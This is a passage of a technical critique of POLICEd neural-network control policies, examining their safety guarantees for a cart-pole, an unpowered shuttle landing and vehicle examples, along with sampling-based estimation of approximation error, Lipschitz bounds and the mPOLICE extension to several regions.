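Bouvier and colleagues used PPO to train a POLICEd policy, which has the affine region, and an ordinary network as a baseline. During training, they encouraged both to meet the dissipation condition at the vertices. In the phase portrait, none of the POLICEd policy's trajectories that enter the buffer cross φ = 0.2, while some of the baseline's trajectories do.

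The portrait does not include the number of trajectories or their starting states. Gymnasium starts the pole within 0.01 rad of upright by default, and a policy that balances it from there should never let it come near 0.1 rad. The plotted trajectories therefore probably began from larger disturbances, and the comparison depends on which disturbances were used.

A bigger omission is that the paper never reports whether the trained policy passed the vertex check. Both this version and the published conference version "assume that our POLICEd controller" enforces the condition, then state that the controller guarantees safety for trajectories entering the buffer. For relative degree 1, the same group had reported the episode at which the policy met its condition. Here the check would take twelve queries to the simulator. Without it, the portrait is evidence that this policy behaved well on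 the plotted trajectories, but the guarantee still depends on the assumption that the policy meets the condition.

### Where the pole and the cart may go

Even if the policy did pass, the guarantee would cover only poles that reach 0.1 rad at less than 1 rad/s. Whether a pole approaches that slowly depends on what the network has learned for smaller angles, where nobody has checked any condition.

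After the pole enters the buffer, it can leave safely by swinging back, whether φ drops below 0.1 rad or φ̇ turns negative first. But the guarantee holds only while the cart stays within its own ranges, so it ends if the cart exceeds 1 m/s, even if the pole is at 0.19 rad and still falling. The main text includes this condition, but the caption to the phase portrait omits it. According to the caption, any pole that reaches 0.1 rad with φ̇ below 1 rad/s will respect the limit.

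The cart's velocity range matters because the cart has to drive under a falling pole to catch it. If friction in the hinge is negligible, holding a pole at a steady angle φ requires the cart to accelerate at g·tan φ, which is about 1 m/s² at 0.1 rad and 2 m/s² at 0.2 rad. A cart that starts from rest and holds the pole at 0.2 rad passes 1 m/s after half a second, when it has moved only 25 centimetres. Slowing a falling pole takes more acceleration than holding a still one. Since φ̈ is never positive in the buffer, even a cart that enters at 1 m/s in the opposite direction exceeds its velocity range after about two seconds there.

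The pole may well have swung back by then, because its angular velocity shrinks by at least a factor of e every tenth of a second. But the designer would have to confirm this for the trajectories of interest or choose a wider velocity range, which may increase ε.

The proof also assumes that the policy responds continuously. EnvPool, a library that runs this environment, lists a frame skip of 2, so each chosen force acts on the cart for two simulator steps. Bouvier and colleagues gave a discrete-time theorem for relative degree 1 but none for higher r. If φ̈ stayed constant during the hold, at or below the value of −10φ̇ when the hold began, φ̇ + 10φ would end no higher than it started, because the braking would not weaken as the pole slowed. However, gravity pulls harder as the pole leans further, so φ̈ can rise before the next decision, and the policy needs some extra margin to cover that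 rise.

### Landing the shuttle

The second plant has three state variables: altitude h, speed v and flight path angle γ, which is the angle of the path above the horizontal and has nothing to do with the discount factor. It is negative during descent. The shuttle has no engine power, like the vehicle for which Harl and Balakrishnan (2008), in *Reentry Terminal Guidance through Sliding Mode Control*, designed a landing guidance law. Bouvier and colleagues take their model from a 2010 article with the same title:

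ḣ = v sin γ

γ̇ = ρvC_L·S/(2m) − (g/v) cos γ

v̇ = −ρv²C_D·S/(2m) − g sin γ

Here ρ is the air density, S is the wing area, and m is the mass. The lift coefficient is C_L = 2.3 sin²a·cos a, and the drag coefficient is C_D = 0.0975 + 0.1819·C_L². The input a is the angle of attack, and the dynamics are not affine in a.

Each episode starts at 500 feet, with a speed between 300 and 400 ft/s and a flight path angle between −30° and −10°, so the initial descent rate is between about 52 and 200 ft/s. The aim is to get below 50 feet with a descent rate of at most 6 ft/s, slow enough for a soft landing. The constrained quantity is y = −h, with y ≤ 0, so ẏ is the descent rate. The buffer runs from 50 feet down to the ground. Its descent rates range from 6 ft/s to 100 ft/s at the far edge, so β is 2 per second.

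Bouvier and colleagues again trained one POLICEd policy and one ordinary policy with PPO, each with three layers of 128 units. The reward penalizes changes in the angle of attack and, at the end of the episode, the remaining altitude and vertical speed, but it has no term for the dissipation condition. The paper does not give the value of ε for the shuttle, the range of γ in the buffer, or the result of a vertex check.

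In the phase portrait, every POLICEd trajectory that enters the buffer reaches the target conditions, while the baseline's trajectories hit the ground at more than 6 ft/s. In a second plot, which shows three trajectories over time, the POLICEd policy brings the shuttle to level flight at touchdown and reduces the angle of attack for landing. The baseline's angle of attack stays saturated.

A policy that keeps its input at the limit is hardly reacting to the state, so this baseline may have trained badly. With only one policy of each kind, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the affine region. The simulation shows that a network with an affine region can learn to pull out of a descent on a plant whose input acts nonlinearly. But it can't be an example of the theorem, because no policy could pass the vertex check for this buffer over the range of speeds and angles the shuttle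 flies.

### More lift than the shuttle has

At the corner where the shuttle is 50 feet up and descending at 100 ft/s, the dissipation condition requires

ḧ ≥ 2·100 + 2ε = 200 + 2ε ft/s²,

an upward acceleration of more than six times gravity. The paper doesn't compare this with what the shuttle can do. To find out, differentiate ḣ = v sin γ, which gives ḧ = v̇ sin γ + vγ̇ cos γ, and substitute the equations for v̇ and γ̇. The two gravity terms add up to −g because sin²γ + cos²γ = 1, leaving

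ḧ = (ρv²S/2m)·(C_L cos γ − C_D sin γ) − g.

In a descent, sin γ is negative, so both lift and drag push the shuttle upward. Both are greatest at the angle of attack with the most lift, about 54.7°, where C_L is 0.885 and C_D is 0.240. The other numbers are S/m = 0.9118 ft²/slug, ρ = 0.0027 slugs/ft³ at sea level and g = 32.174 ft/s². (The paper prints g as 32,174, an obvious misprint.)

At a speed of 400 ft/s and a descent rate of 100 ft/s, the flight path angle is −14.5° and the factor ρv²S/2m is about 197 ft/s². The greatest upward acceleration is then 197 × 0.917 − 32, or about 148 ft/s², which is well short of 200 even with ε = 0.

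A faster shuttle would have more lift, but the starting states limit its speed. Lift acts at right angles to the motion and drag slows the craft, so only gravity can speed it up. Even without drag, a dive from 500 to 50 feet would take it from 400 to only 435 ft/s, but it would need about 454 ft/s to produce 200 ft/s² at this corner.

| Speed at 50 feet | Greatest upward acceleration at 100 ft/s descent | Highest top descent rate for a 50-foot buffer, with ε = 0 |
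|---|---|---|
| 300 ft/s | 69 ft/s² | 59 ft/s |
| 400 ft/s | 148 ft/s² | 86 ft/s |
| 435 ft/s | 181 ft/s² | 95 ft/s |

The last column gives the largest ẏ_max for which the required acceleration, ẏ_max²/50, is available.

This explains how the simulated landings could succeed without a guarantee. A constant deceleration of 100 ft/s² is enough to stop a 100 ft/s descent within 50 feet. A shuttle flying at 400 ft/s can decelerate that quickly, but one flying at 300 ft/s can't. From the same height and descent rate, the slower shuttle would hit the ground at a vertical speed above 50 ft/s under any policy, even though its speed and height are within the buffer's limits.

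Limited inputs are hard to handle even for methods that know the equations. In *RPCBF*, Knoedler, So and colleagues (2024) say it is difficult to guarantee safety at high relative degree under both disturbances and input constraints. For the shuttle, though, a few queries at the fast corner would have revealed the problem before training, and the designer could then have lowered ẏ_max or started the buffer higher up.

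### Coordinates that lose the speed

The policy's input is s = (h, ḣ, γ) rather than the original state (h, γ, v). Bouvier and colleagues describe this change of coordinates as invertible and easy to obtain from geometry. Recovering the speed from v = ḣ/sin γ works in a descent but not in level flight, which the POLICEd policy achieves at touchdown. In level flight, ḣ and γ are both zero at any speed, so the network receives the same input at 200 ft/s as at 400 ft/s, although the shuttle has four times as much lift at the higher speed.

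Inside the buffer the descent rate is at least 6 ft/s, which keeps ḣ away from zero and the inverse defined. But the buffer is a polytope that combines each pair of altitude and descent rate with every flight path angle in a fixed range, and many of those combinations are unrealistic for a shuttle. If the range extends to −10°, for example, one vertex has a descent rate of 6 ft/s at that angle, which means a speed of 35 ft/s. At that speed the shuttle has almost no lift and accelerates downward at about 31 ft/s², but the dissipation condition requires an upward acceleration of at least 12 ft/s².

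The shuttle needs a speed of about 201 ft/s to pass the check at that slow vertex, so the range of flight path angles can't go below about −1.7°. At such shallow angles, a shuttle flying at 435 ft/s descends at only 13 ft/s. No range of angles makes this buffer work, because either the condition fails at a vertex or the guarantee leaves out nearly all of the fast descents it was designed for.

### The last three feet

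The lower bound of 6 ft/s also causes a problem near the ground. An appendix to the paper proves that the buffer's lower bounds never exceed its upper bounds only if the lower bound on ẏ is zero or negative. In the main text of both versions, the bound is also chosen this way. But in the shuttle buffer, the upper bound on the descent rate is 2h, which is less than 6 ft/s when the shuttle is below 3 feet. No state there can satisfy both bounds, so the buffer stops 3 feet above the ground.

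The theorem still holds here, since its conclusion applies only until the trajectory crosses a lower bound. If the other premises held, the shuttle would slow to 6 ft/s at a height of at least 3 feet, which meets the stated target. Below 3 feet, nothing constrains the policy. A policy that cut all lift at that height while descending at 6 ft/s would touch down at about 15 ft/s. Bouvier and colleagues write in the description of their code that the method guarantees the shuttle will never land at more than 6 ft/s vertically, but that wouldn't follow even if the policy had passed every check.

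Lowering the bound to zero would satisfy the lemma but bring level flight into the buffer, where the coordinate change fails. Using the speed v as the third coordinate instead of γ fixes this. Then sin γ = ḣ/v recovers the angle at any speed, as long as the shuttle isn't flying straight up or down, and the buffer no longer contains unrealistically slow flight. The lower bound on ẏ can then be zero. For speeds down to 300 ft/s and descent rates up to 100 ft/s, a buffer starting at 200 feet would require 50 + 2ε ft/s² at the fast corner, and the shuttle could produce about 68. However, ε may not be small enough, since lift grows with the square of the speed.

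The speed would also have to stay in its chosen range, and an unpowered craft can't keep it there for long. In level flight at 300 ft/s, drag slows the shuttle by about 12 ft/s per second. Below roughly 172 ft/s, even maximum lift can't support the shuttle's weight. So no policy can keep h ≥ 0 forever in these equations, which don't model the ground. Any guarantee for the shuttle can cover only a finite time, as the theorem's does.

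### A trajectory at relative degree three

A real shuttle can't change its angle of attack instantly, because its control surfaces take time to turn the nose. Bouvier and colleagues point out that their policy is a continuous function of the state, so the commanded angle never jumps. They mention adding an integrator, ȧ = u, as a possible alternative, though this would make the inverse of T more complicated. The integrator would make r = 3, and the inverse would then have to recover the angle of attack from ḧ. Doing so requires the lift curve, which is unknown, and even with the curve, two different angles can produce the same lift.

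Both simulations have r = 2, so a simpler plant has to show what the premises mean at r = 3. Take a vehicle on a track whose input sets the rate of change of its acceleration. Let the limit be at y = 0, with a 20-metre buffer and a top speed of 10 m/s, so β = 0.5 per second. Set the lower bounds to 0 for ẏ and −5 m/s² for ÿ, the highest values that the paper's lemma allows. At entry the vehicle must satisfy

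−5 ≤ ÿ < −0.5ẏ.

A vehicle approaching at constant speed has ÿ = 0 and fails the condition, so it has to start braking before it reaches the buffer, which begins 20 metres from the limit. Suppose the vehicle cruises at 10 m/s and can change its acceleration by at most 3 m/s² each second. If it increases its braking at that maximum rate, after about 1.27 seconds it has slowed to 7.6 m/s and is braking at 3.8 m/s², just enough to meet the condition as it enters the buffer. It travels 11.7 metres in that time, so it must begin braking nearly 32 metres from the limit.

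Braking too hard also puts the vehicle outside the buffer. At 7.6 m/s the permitted braking at entry is between 3.8 and 5 m/s², so 6 m/s² is too hard. The vehicle can also leave the buffer this way after entry, because the dissipation condition limits how quickly the policy may ease the brakes but not how hard it may apply them. Leaving this way does no immediate harm, since the vehicle stays below both sloping bounds while it is moving forwards at less than 10 m/s and braking at more than 5 m/s². The theorem applies again if the braking eases to 5 m/s² before the vehicle stops.

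In the buffer, ÿ + βẏ starts negative and can't increase, so ÿ is still negative when the vehicle stops (ẏ = 0). The vehicle therefore starts to reverse and leaves the buffer through the lower bound on speed. This exit was safe at r = 2 because the policy could hold ÿ at or below zero whenever ẏ = 0, but at r = 3 it can't set ÿ directly. Outside the buffer, the policy may push the vehicle forwards again, and when ẏ returns to zero, ÿ may be positive, which is above the buffer's upper bound. If the vehicle is then 1 metre from the limit with ÿ = 3 m/s², and it can still change its acceleration by only 3 m/s² each second, it needs 2 metres to stop and will cross the limit whatever the policy does.

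Setting the lower speed bound below zero largely avoids this. With a bound of −5 m/s, the vertex check also covers slow reversing. In that range, the inequality on ÿ + βẏ keeps ẏ negative once the vehicle has started to back away, so it can't move forwards again before it leaves the buffer. The change adds only two vertices to the buffer's original five.

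## What samples can establish about an unknown plant

For the pendulum, the vertex check takes only twelve queries, but it proves nothing unless ε is large enough. That condition must hold for every state in the buffer, and with a black-box plant the designer has only a finite set of samples to support it.

### Why the largest sampled error is not enough

The pendulum's ε of 0.53 rad/s² came from a least-squares fit to the sampled states. Bouvier and colleagues advise overestimating ε because the inequality may fail at states missing from the data, but they give no rule for how much to add. In their paper on relative degree 1, they list this as an open problem for high-dimensional plants.

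The least-squares fit's largest error at the samples is a lower bound on its largest error over the whole buffer. This sample error may still be a valid ε, because another affine function may fit the plant better, but the data can't show this. A linear program can find the affine function with the smallest maximum error at the samples. That error never exceeds the smallest valid ε, so it can prove that a proposed ε is too small, but it can't prove that a proposed ε is large enough.

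Samples can miss a disturbance that lies between them. Suppose the track of the vehicle with the 20-metre buffer has a short downhill ramp between 1.8 and 1.2 metres from the limit, where gravity adds 2 m/s². Acceleration measured at every whole metre before the limit, at many speeds and inputs, would still always be ÿ = u. This perfect fit suggests ε = 0, and the policy u = −0.5ẏ passes the vertex check. But under that policy, a vehicle that reaches the ramp at just under 0.9 m/s, within the sloping bound, leaves it at almost 1.6 m/s and crosses the limit at almost 1 m/s. A finer grid would find this ramp but could miss a shorter one.

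### A known Lipschitz constant

Samples can cover the gaps between them only if something limits how quickly the plant changes. The usual assumption is a known Lipschitz constant L, which means here that the fit's error changes by at most L times the distance between two states. If every state in the buffer lies within a distance ρ of some sample, then

ε = (largest sampled error) + L·ρ

is valid. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, give the general form of this argument: an inequality that holds at every sample with a margin of L·ρ holds everywhere. For a deterministic plant the result involves no probability, so the guarantee remains a hard one, conditional on L.

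The cost is the number of samples. In n dimensions, a cube with side d has corners at a distance of d√n/2 from its centre. To keep L·ρ below a margin m, a grid with one sample at the centre of each cube therefore needs

d ≤ 2m/(L√n).

If the coordinates are scaled so that the buffer fits into a box with sides of length 1, and L = 5 and m = 0.1 in the units of y^(r), then in four dimensions d is 0.02 and the grid has 50⁴ = 6.25 million samples. In ten dimensions the grid needs 80 samples along each side, or about 10¹⁹ in total. A simulator that runs a million steps a second would finish the first grid in about six seconds and the second in about 340,000 years.

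A designer who does not know the slope bound L can use a known bound on curvature instead. *A Decomposition-Based Data-Driven Branch-and-Bound Approach for Black-Box Global Optimization* (2026) assumes a known limit on how fast the slope of the error can change, then bounds the slope at each sample by comparing the sample with its neighbours.

### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

If L is unknown, the obvious estimate is the steepest slope between any two samples. Like the largest sampled error, this estimate can be too low, because a steeper slope may lie between the samples. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, points out that L is a maximum over the entire space, so estimating an upper bound on it would require sampling every point.

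Keslin instead constructs a lower confidence bound, which lies below L with probability at least 1 − α and approaches L as the samples accumulate. He suggests that with a large α the bound could serve as an upper bound "in some sense". But safety requires a minimum probability that the estimate is at least L, and this guarantee gives only a maximum. With α = 0.9, that maximum is 90%, and the actual probability may be much lower.

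Other methods extrapolate beyond the steepest slope in the data. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes one that repeatedly draws a batch of sample pairs and records the steepest slope in each batch. The method then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for maxima that have an upper limit, to these slopes and takes the fitted limit as L. This may work well when the steep regions are large enough for samples to land in them. On the vehicle's track, though, every slope in the fit's error would be zero, so the method would have nothing to extrapolate from.

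Convergence results do not remove the problem either. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, propose a least-squares method that needs less computation than earlier methods that converge to L. However, convergence describes what happens with unlimited data. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) gives a rate for random samples. In the worst case, the chance of missing L by more than a tolerance τ is at most

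3·exp(−N·κ·τ^(2n−1)),

where N is the number of samples and κ is a constant that depends on the dimension n. To halve τ at the same level of confidence, one needs 2⁷ = 128 times as many samples in four dimensions and 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, times as many in ten.

Bounding a function's values from samples requires a bound L on its slope, and a finite-sample bound on the error in estimating L requires a further assumption, such as a bound on curvature. *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (2026) calls a guaranteed upper bound on smoothness intractable without further regularity assumptions. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) estimates the Lipschitz constant of a probability density and needs bounds on higher derivatives to bound the estimate's error.

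Stopping this regress requires knowledge that doesn't come from the samples. A railway engineer may know, for example, that the track's gradient never changes by more than a certain amount per metre. Even this modest knowledge makes the plant less of a black box.

Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, use samples and a known Lipschitz constant L to guarantee safety. They divide the state space into simplices with samples at their corners and learn a barrier function that is affine on each simplex. In a simplex of diameter c, a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from the weighted average of its corner values by at most L·c. With this margin, one-step samples are enough to prove that some permitted input always keeps the state in the safe set. They demonstrate the method on two-dimensional systems. They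 defend the assumption that L is known by citing the many methods for estimating it from data, but those methods don't supply a guaranteed upper bound, so the safety guarantee is deterministic only if the designer has one.

### Random samples and the scenario bound

Without a Lipschitz constant, a designer can still use random samples to estimate a bound on an affine fit's error over most of the buffer. The scenario approach chooses the fit by solving an optimization problem with one constraint per sample. It finds the affine function of the state that minimizes μ, the largest error at any sample. In n dimensions, the problem has n + 2 unknowns: n slopes, one constant and μ.

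In the version that Samari and colleagues give, the designer draws N states independently from a fixed distribution over the buffer, with

N ≥ (2/η)·(ln(1/δ) + n + 2).

Then, with confidence at least 1 − δ, the error exceeds μ on at most a fraction η of the buffer, measured by the same distribution. For η = 0.1% and δ = one in a million, N is 39,632 in four dimensions and 51,632 in ten. N grows only linearly with dimension, and the theorem does not require the plant to be smooth.

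This theorem doesn't cover the fit that Bouvier and colleagues use, because least squares solves a different problem. Fitting on one set of samples and taking the largest error on a fresh set avoids this limitation. The probability that the error exceeds that maximum on more than a share η of the buffer is at most (1 − η)^N, because all N fresh samples would have to miss that part. For the same η and δ, 13,809 fresh samples are enough in any dimension.

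However, the guarantee is now that ε is probably valid on 99.9% of the buffer, which does not mean that 99.9% of trajectories are safe. The ramp on the vehicle's track takes up only 0.45% of the triangular buffer, so 100 uniform samples would all miss it with a probability of about 64%. Yet any vehicle that comes within 1.2 metres of the limit must first cross the ramp. Any region where ε is not valid, however thin, may lie across every path to the limit. Samari and colleagues note more generally that the scenario bound can't exclude rare violations that may be critical, and that driving η to zero takes infinitely many samples.

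To bound the share of unsafe trajectories, the designer has to sample whole trajectories from the starting distribution, as in the 500 test episodes of the robot arm. This statistical test of the closed loop doesn't use the buffer or the theorem.

### Which policy the estimate is for

When r = 1, a single estimate of ε is valid for every policy, but the samples must cover the inputs as well as the states. The robot arm has ten state components and seven inputs, so its samples must cover 17 dimensions.

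For higher r, ε depends on the current policy, so further training can make an estimate of ε invalid. Suppose a vehicle's brakes respond slightly nonlinearly, so that its acceleration contains a term 0.04u². Over an input range of width W, the best affine approximation to this term is wrong by at most 0.04W²/8. A policy whose inputs in the buffer span 5 m/s² needs an ε of 0.125 m/s². If further training widens the span to 10 m/s², the required ε rises to 0.5 m/s².

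The designer should therefore freeze the policy, estimate ε, and only then check the vertices. Bouvier and colleagues give a single ε of 0.53 for the pendulum before they describe the training, and they don't say which policy it applies to.

With this order of work, the affine region may not be needed. Once the policy is frozen and a Lipschitz constant L for ÿ + βẏ is available, the designer can skip ε and test whether ÿ + βẏ ≤ −L·ρ at each grid point. If the test passes at every point, ÿ + βẏ ≤ 0 throughout the buffer, and this holds for any Lipschitz policy, affine or not. Bouvier and colleagues argue that without POLICE one would have to check the condition at many intermediate points, which would take much more computation. But a sound estimate of ε also requires sampling those points. POLICE saves work when one estimate of ε can be reused for many policies, as it can for r = 1, or for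 higher r if the designer uses the stricter ε that covers all inputs. Each new version of the policy can then be checked during training with a few queries at the vertices.

### When ε is slightly too small

Suppose the pendulum's policy just passes the check with ε = 0.53, but the smallest valid value is 0.63. At the vertices, φ̈ is at most −1.06 − 10φ̇. The affine approximation may exceed φ̈ by 0.63, so it is at most −0.43 − 10φ̇ at the vertices and therefore throughout the buffer. The real φ̈ may exceed the approximation by another 0.63, which leaves only

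φ̈ ≤ 0.2 − 10φ̇.

The quantity φ̇ + 10φ, which the theorem needs to stay constant or fall, may now grow by 0.2 rad/s every second. In the worst case, the pole's speed settles at 0.02 rad/s instead of shrinking to zero, so the pole keeps moving slowly towards its limit. If it enters the buffer at 0.9 rad/s, it can cross the 0.2 rad limit about 0.6 seconds later at roughly 0.02 rad/s. This estimate assumes that the same inequality holds in the narrow region between the buffer's sloping side and the limit. The condition doesn't require the pole to turn back, so it can keep moving past the limit.

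The weaker condition with a positive gain k behaves better here. With ψ₁ = 10(0.2 − φ) − φ̇, the same error in ε gives

dψ₁/dt ≥ −kψ₁ − 0.2.

If ψ₁ starts positive, it never falls below −0.2/k. For k = 10 this is −0.02 rad/s, so φ̇ ≤ 10(0.2 − φ) + 0.02. The right-hand side is zero at φ = 0.202, so the pole can't move past that angle. The overshoot is at most 0.002 rad, and a designer can allow for it by setting the limit at 0.198 rad. In general, if ε is too small by Δ, the overshoot is at most 2Δ/(βk). These bounds require the affine region to extend slightly beyond the sloping side, so that the inequality also holds in the strip the pole may enter.

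Control theorists call a bounded violation of this kind input-to-state safety. *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (2025) uses the idea to make safety less sensitive to disturbances. For the pendulum, k = 0 requires more braking than k = 10 but is less robust to errors in ε.

### Finite time steps

When a simulator returns only states, the designer estimates φ̈ by dividing the change in φ̇ over one step by the step length δt. This gives the average φ̈ over the step. If φ̈ can change by at most J per second while the input is held, the average differs from the value at the start of the step by at most ½J·δt.

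The theorem for high relative degree also assumes continuous time. For r = 2 it carries over easily to a simulator that uses explicit Euler steps, where v stands for ẏ and a for ÿ:

y_{k+1} = y_k + δt·v_k,  v_{k+1} = v_k + δt·a_k.

The quantity v + βy changes by δt·(a_k + βv_k) in one step, and the dissipation condition makes this at most zero. So v_k stays below β(y_max − y_k), as in continuous time. Putting this into the position update gives

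y_max − y_{k+1} > (1 − β·δt)·(y_max − y_k).

The right-hand side can't be negative if β·δt ≤ 1, so the state stays below the limit. If β·δt is greater than 1, a single step can take it past the limit. The pendulum has β = 10 per second, so β·δt is 0.2 for steps of 0.02 seconds and 0.4 if each input lasts two steps. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) uses a condition of the same form, in which a barrier value may shrink by at most a fixed fraction per step. With a positive gain k, the same calculation also requires k·δt ≤ 1.

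A real plant keeps moving between controller updates. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) warns that imposing conditions only at the sampling instants can allow brief violations in between. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) derives a correction for barrier functions of any relative degree. The correction adds ½M·δt to the required rate of change of ψᵣ₋₁, where M bounds the magnitude of that function's second derivative while the input is held.

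This can be expensive. At the pendulum's fast corners φ̈ is about −11 rad/s², which alone contributes β × 11 = 110 rad/s³ to M. If each input lasts 0.04 seconds, the policy has to brake harder by 2.2 rad/s². Most of that is unnecessary in this buffer, because this part of the second derivative comes from the pole slowing down, which helps. The proof of Liu and colleagues uses only a lower bound on the second derivative. What can do harm is φ̈ rising during the hold as the pole leans further. If it rises by at most J per second and the pole keeps slowing, it is enough to require

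φ̈ ≤ −10φ̇ − ½J·δt

at the start of each hold. With J = 15 rad/s³, the extra braking is 0.3 rad/s². For a black box, however, J is one more number that the designer has to know or assume. Liu and colleagues prove that a finite M exists on a bounded set of states, but they compute the second derivative from the plant's equations. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) also handles high relative degree between samples, and it assumes Lipschitz constants for the barrier function and its Lie derivatives.

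### Noise and disturbances

On hardware, the finite differences amplify measurement noise. If each reading of φ̇ may be wrong by 0.001 rad/s, the difference between two readings may be wrong by 0.002 rad/s, and dividing by the 0.02-second time step gives an error of up to 0.1 rad/s² in φ̈. If the sensor measures only the angle, an error of 0.0001 rad in each of three successive readings can change the estimate of φ̈ by 1 rad/s², about twice the ε for the pendulum. Longer time steps reduce this error but average φ̈ over a longer time.

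Noise also makes L harder to estimate. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) subtracts twice the noise bound from each difference between outputs before computing a slope. This keeps noise from inflating the estimate, but it further lowers an estimate that is already a lower bound. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) notes that, with noisy data, its estimate of L converges only in the limit of infinite data, and finite data give a confidence bound.

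A bounded disturbance is easier to include. If wind can change φ̈ by at most D in either direction, and the designer checks the vertices in a simulator without wind, the condition becomes

φ̈ ≤ −2ε − D − βφ̇.

If the wind also blows during the check, a favourable gust may make the policy look better than it is, so the margin has to be 2D. For disturbances without a known bound, *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) proves a probabilistic guarantee from samples of the disturbance, at a chosen confidence level. This guarantee also requires a Lipschitz constant, which the designer derives from known equations or estimates from data with some confidence.

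### From the simulator to the robot

All of these checks apply to the plant that the designer queried, so if that was a simulator, the guarantee applies only to the simulator. Bouvier and colleagues assume no model mismatch, and they say that robust control methods could readily extend their approach to uncertain dynamics. If the real φ̈ differs from the simulated one by at most Δ throughout the buffer, subtracting Δ from the right-hand side of the condition is enough to account for the mismatch.

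That Δ may be large compared with the existing margin. At the pendulum's fast corners, the motor has to produce a deceleration of at least 11 rad/s², and more to overcome gravity. A real motor 10% weaker than the simulated one would fall short by at least 1.1 rad/s², which is more than the 2ε margin of 1.06.

Finding Δ is also harder than finding ε because it requires measurements on the real machine. Samari and colleagues consider grid sampling and the scenario approach suited mainly to simulators, since both require many separate starts from chosen or randomly drawn states. The small robot arm described in the first section took about five seconds to return to its home pose. At that rate, resets would take 55 hours for the 39,632 samples of the four-dimensional scenario bound and about a year for the 6.25 million samples of the grid.

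## Several constraints at once, and systems whose state jumps

Bouvier and colleagues enforce only one of the pendulum's two limits, φ ≤ 0.2. Enforcing the other, −φ ≤ 0.2, requires a second buffer that mirrors the first. It covers φ between −0.2 and −0.1 rad and φ̇ between −(2 + 10φ) and 0 rad/s. The policy must be affine there too and must satisfy φ̈ ≥ 2ε − 10φ̇ at 12 more vertices.

POLICE makes a network affine on one convex region. The obvious shortcut is to give it the vertices of both buffers at once. The network is then affine on their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both, which includes the upright position. For this pendulum, that restriction does little harm. If ε is 0.53 in both buffers, a policy whose force produces roughly φ̈ = −15φ − 10φ̇ passes at all 24 vertices, and engineers often balance poles with linear feedback.

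Requiring an affine policy is more limiting in other tasks. Suppose a robot that takes velocity commands moves along a corridor with two charging points and should drive to the nearer one. An affine policy that pushes the robot inwards at both ends of the corridor has exactly one resting point, so it can't do this.

### Why running POLICE twice can fail

If one instead runs POLICE on the first region and then on the second, the second run can undo the first, because POLICE only shifts biases.

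For example, a unit with z = x₁ − c switches on along the vertical line x₁ = c. Suppose the first region is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0.5), and the second is a square above it, with x₁ from 0.5 to 1.5 and x₂ from 2 to 3. If c = 0.5, the line cuts the triangle. Two of the triangle's three corners have negative z, so the vote is negative and POLICE moves the line to x₁ = 1, where it cuts the square. The vote there is a tie, which counts as positive, so POLICE moves the line back to x₁ = 0.5. Running POLICE on the two regions in turn can repeat these moves forever, even though a line at x₁ = 2 would miss both regions.

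Some combinations of signs cannot be reached by changing biases alone. Ataei and colleagues give the example of a unit wx + b with w > 0 that should be on throughout [0, 1] and off throughout [2, 3]. The first requirement means b ≥ 0 and the second means b ≤ −3w, so no bias satisfies both. A negative weight solves the problem. For example, 1.5 − x is positive on [0, 1] and negative on [2, 3].

### A separate activation pattern for each region

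Their method, mPOLICE, therefore adjusts weights as well as biases. It works as follows:

1. For each region, give every unit a sign, either by majority vote among the region's vertices or from the average pre-activation there.
2. If two regions have the same signs in every unit of every layer, flip a few signs for one of them, usually in units whose pre-activations are close to zero.
3. In each layer, find the smallest change to the weights and biases that gives every unit its assigned sign, with margin δ ≥ 0, at every vertex of every region.

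The last step is a quadratic program. Choosing the signs and weights together would be NP-hard, so the method sets the signs with quick rules.

The paper's theorem applies POLICE's layer-by-layer argument to each region separately. It doesn't show that the quadratic program has a solution. For two disjoint convex regions, the first layer's program always has a solution because a plane can separate the regions. With three intervals along a line, no first-layer unit can be on in the outer two and off in the middle one, so a flip in step 2 can leave the program without a solution.

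The control theorems require only that the policy be affine on each buffer, so safety doesn't require different activation patterns. Different patterns give the policy freedom to behave differently in each buffer, but that freedom can be small. In a network with one hidden layer, if two buffers' patterns differ in a single unit, their affine functions differ only by a multiple of that unit's pre-activation.

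### The mPOLICE experiments

None of the experiments involve control. In one, a network with a single layer of 32 units learned to separate two spirals while remaining affine on two squares. It trained without enforcement for 30 epochs (passes through the data), and then the method enforced the patterns after every epoch. The loss jumped at the first enforcement and then declined. Borders between affine pieces crossed both squares before enforcement, but none did afterwards.

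Another experiment also constrained the network's output. The network learned sin(x), but its output had to equal sin(π/3), about 0.87, on one interval and stay at or below −0.5 on another. It trained normally for 1,000 epochs, then for up to 200 more with a growing penalty for violations at the intervals' endpoints.

| | After ordinary training | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error outside the intervals | 0.0044 | 0.0072 |
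| Constraint violation | 0.0260 | 0.0008 |
| Time for the stage | 46.9 s | 14.1 s |

mPOLICE makes the network exactly affine, but a penalty only pushes its output towards the required values and may leave a small violation. A policy trained this way should therefore aim for slightly more braking than the dissipation condition requires.

The designer must also check the vertices after the last enforcement step, because that step changes the weights. In one experiment, Ataei and colleagues enforced the patterns only every 50 epochs, and the network may stop being affine on the regions between those steps.

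Enforcement added about 5–25% to training time in the spiral and regression experiments and did not slow the finished network. The time it took grew steadily with the number of vertices and quickly with the network's width and depth. The timing tests went up to only 64 vertices and 64 units per layer, whereas the shuttle policies had 128 units per layer and a buffer for a seven-joint arm has 12,288 vertices.

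### Covering a region in pieces

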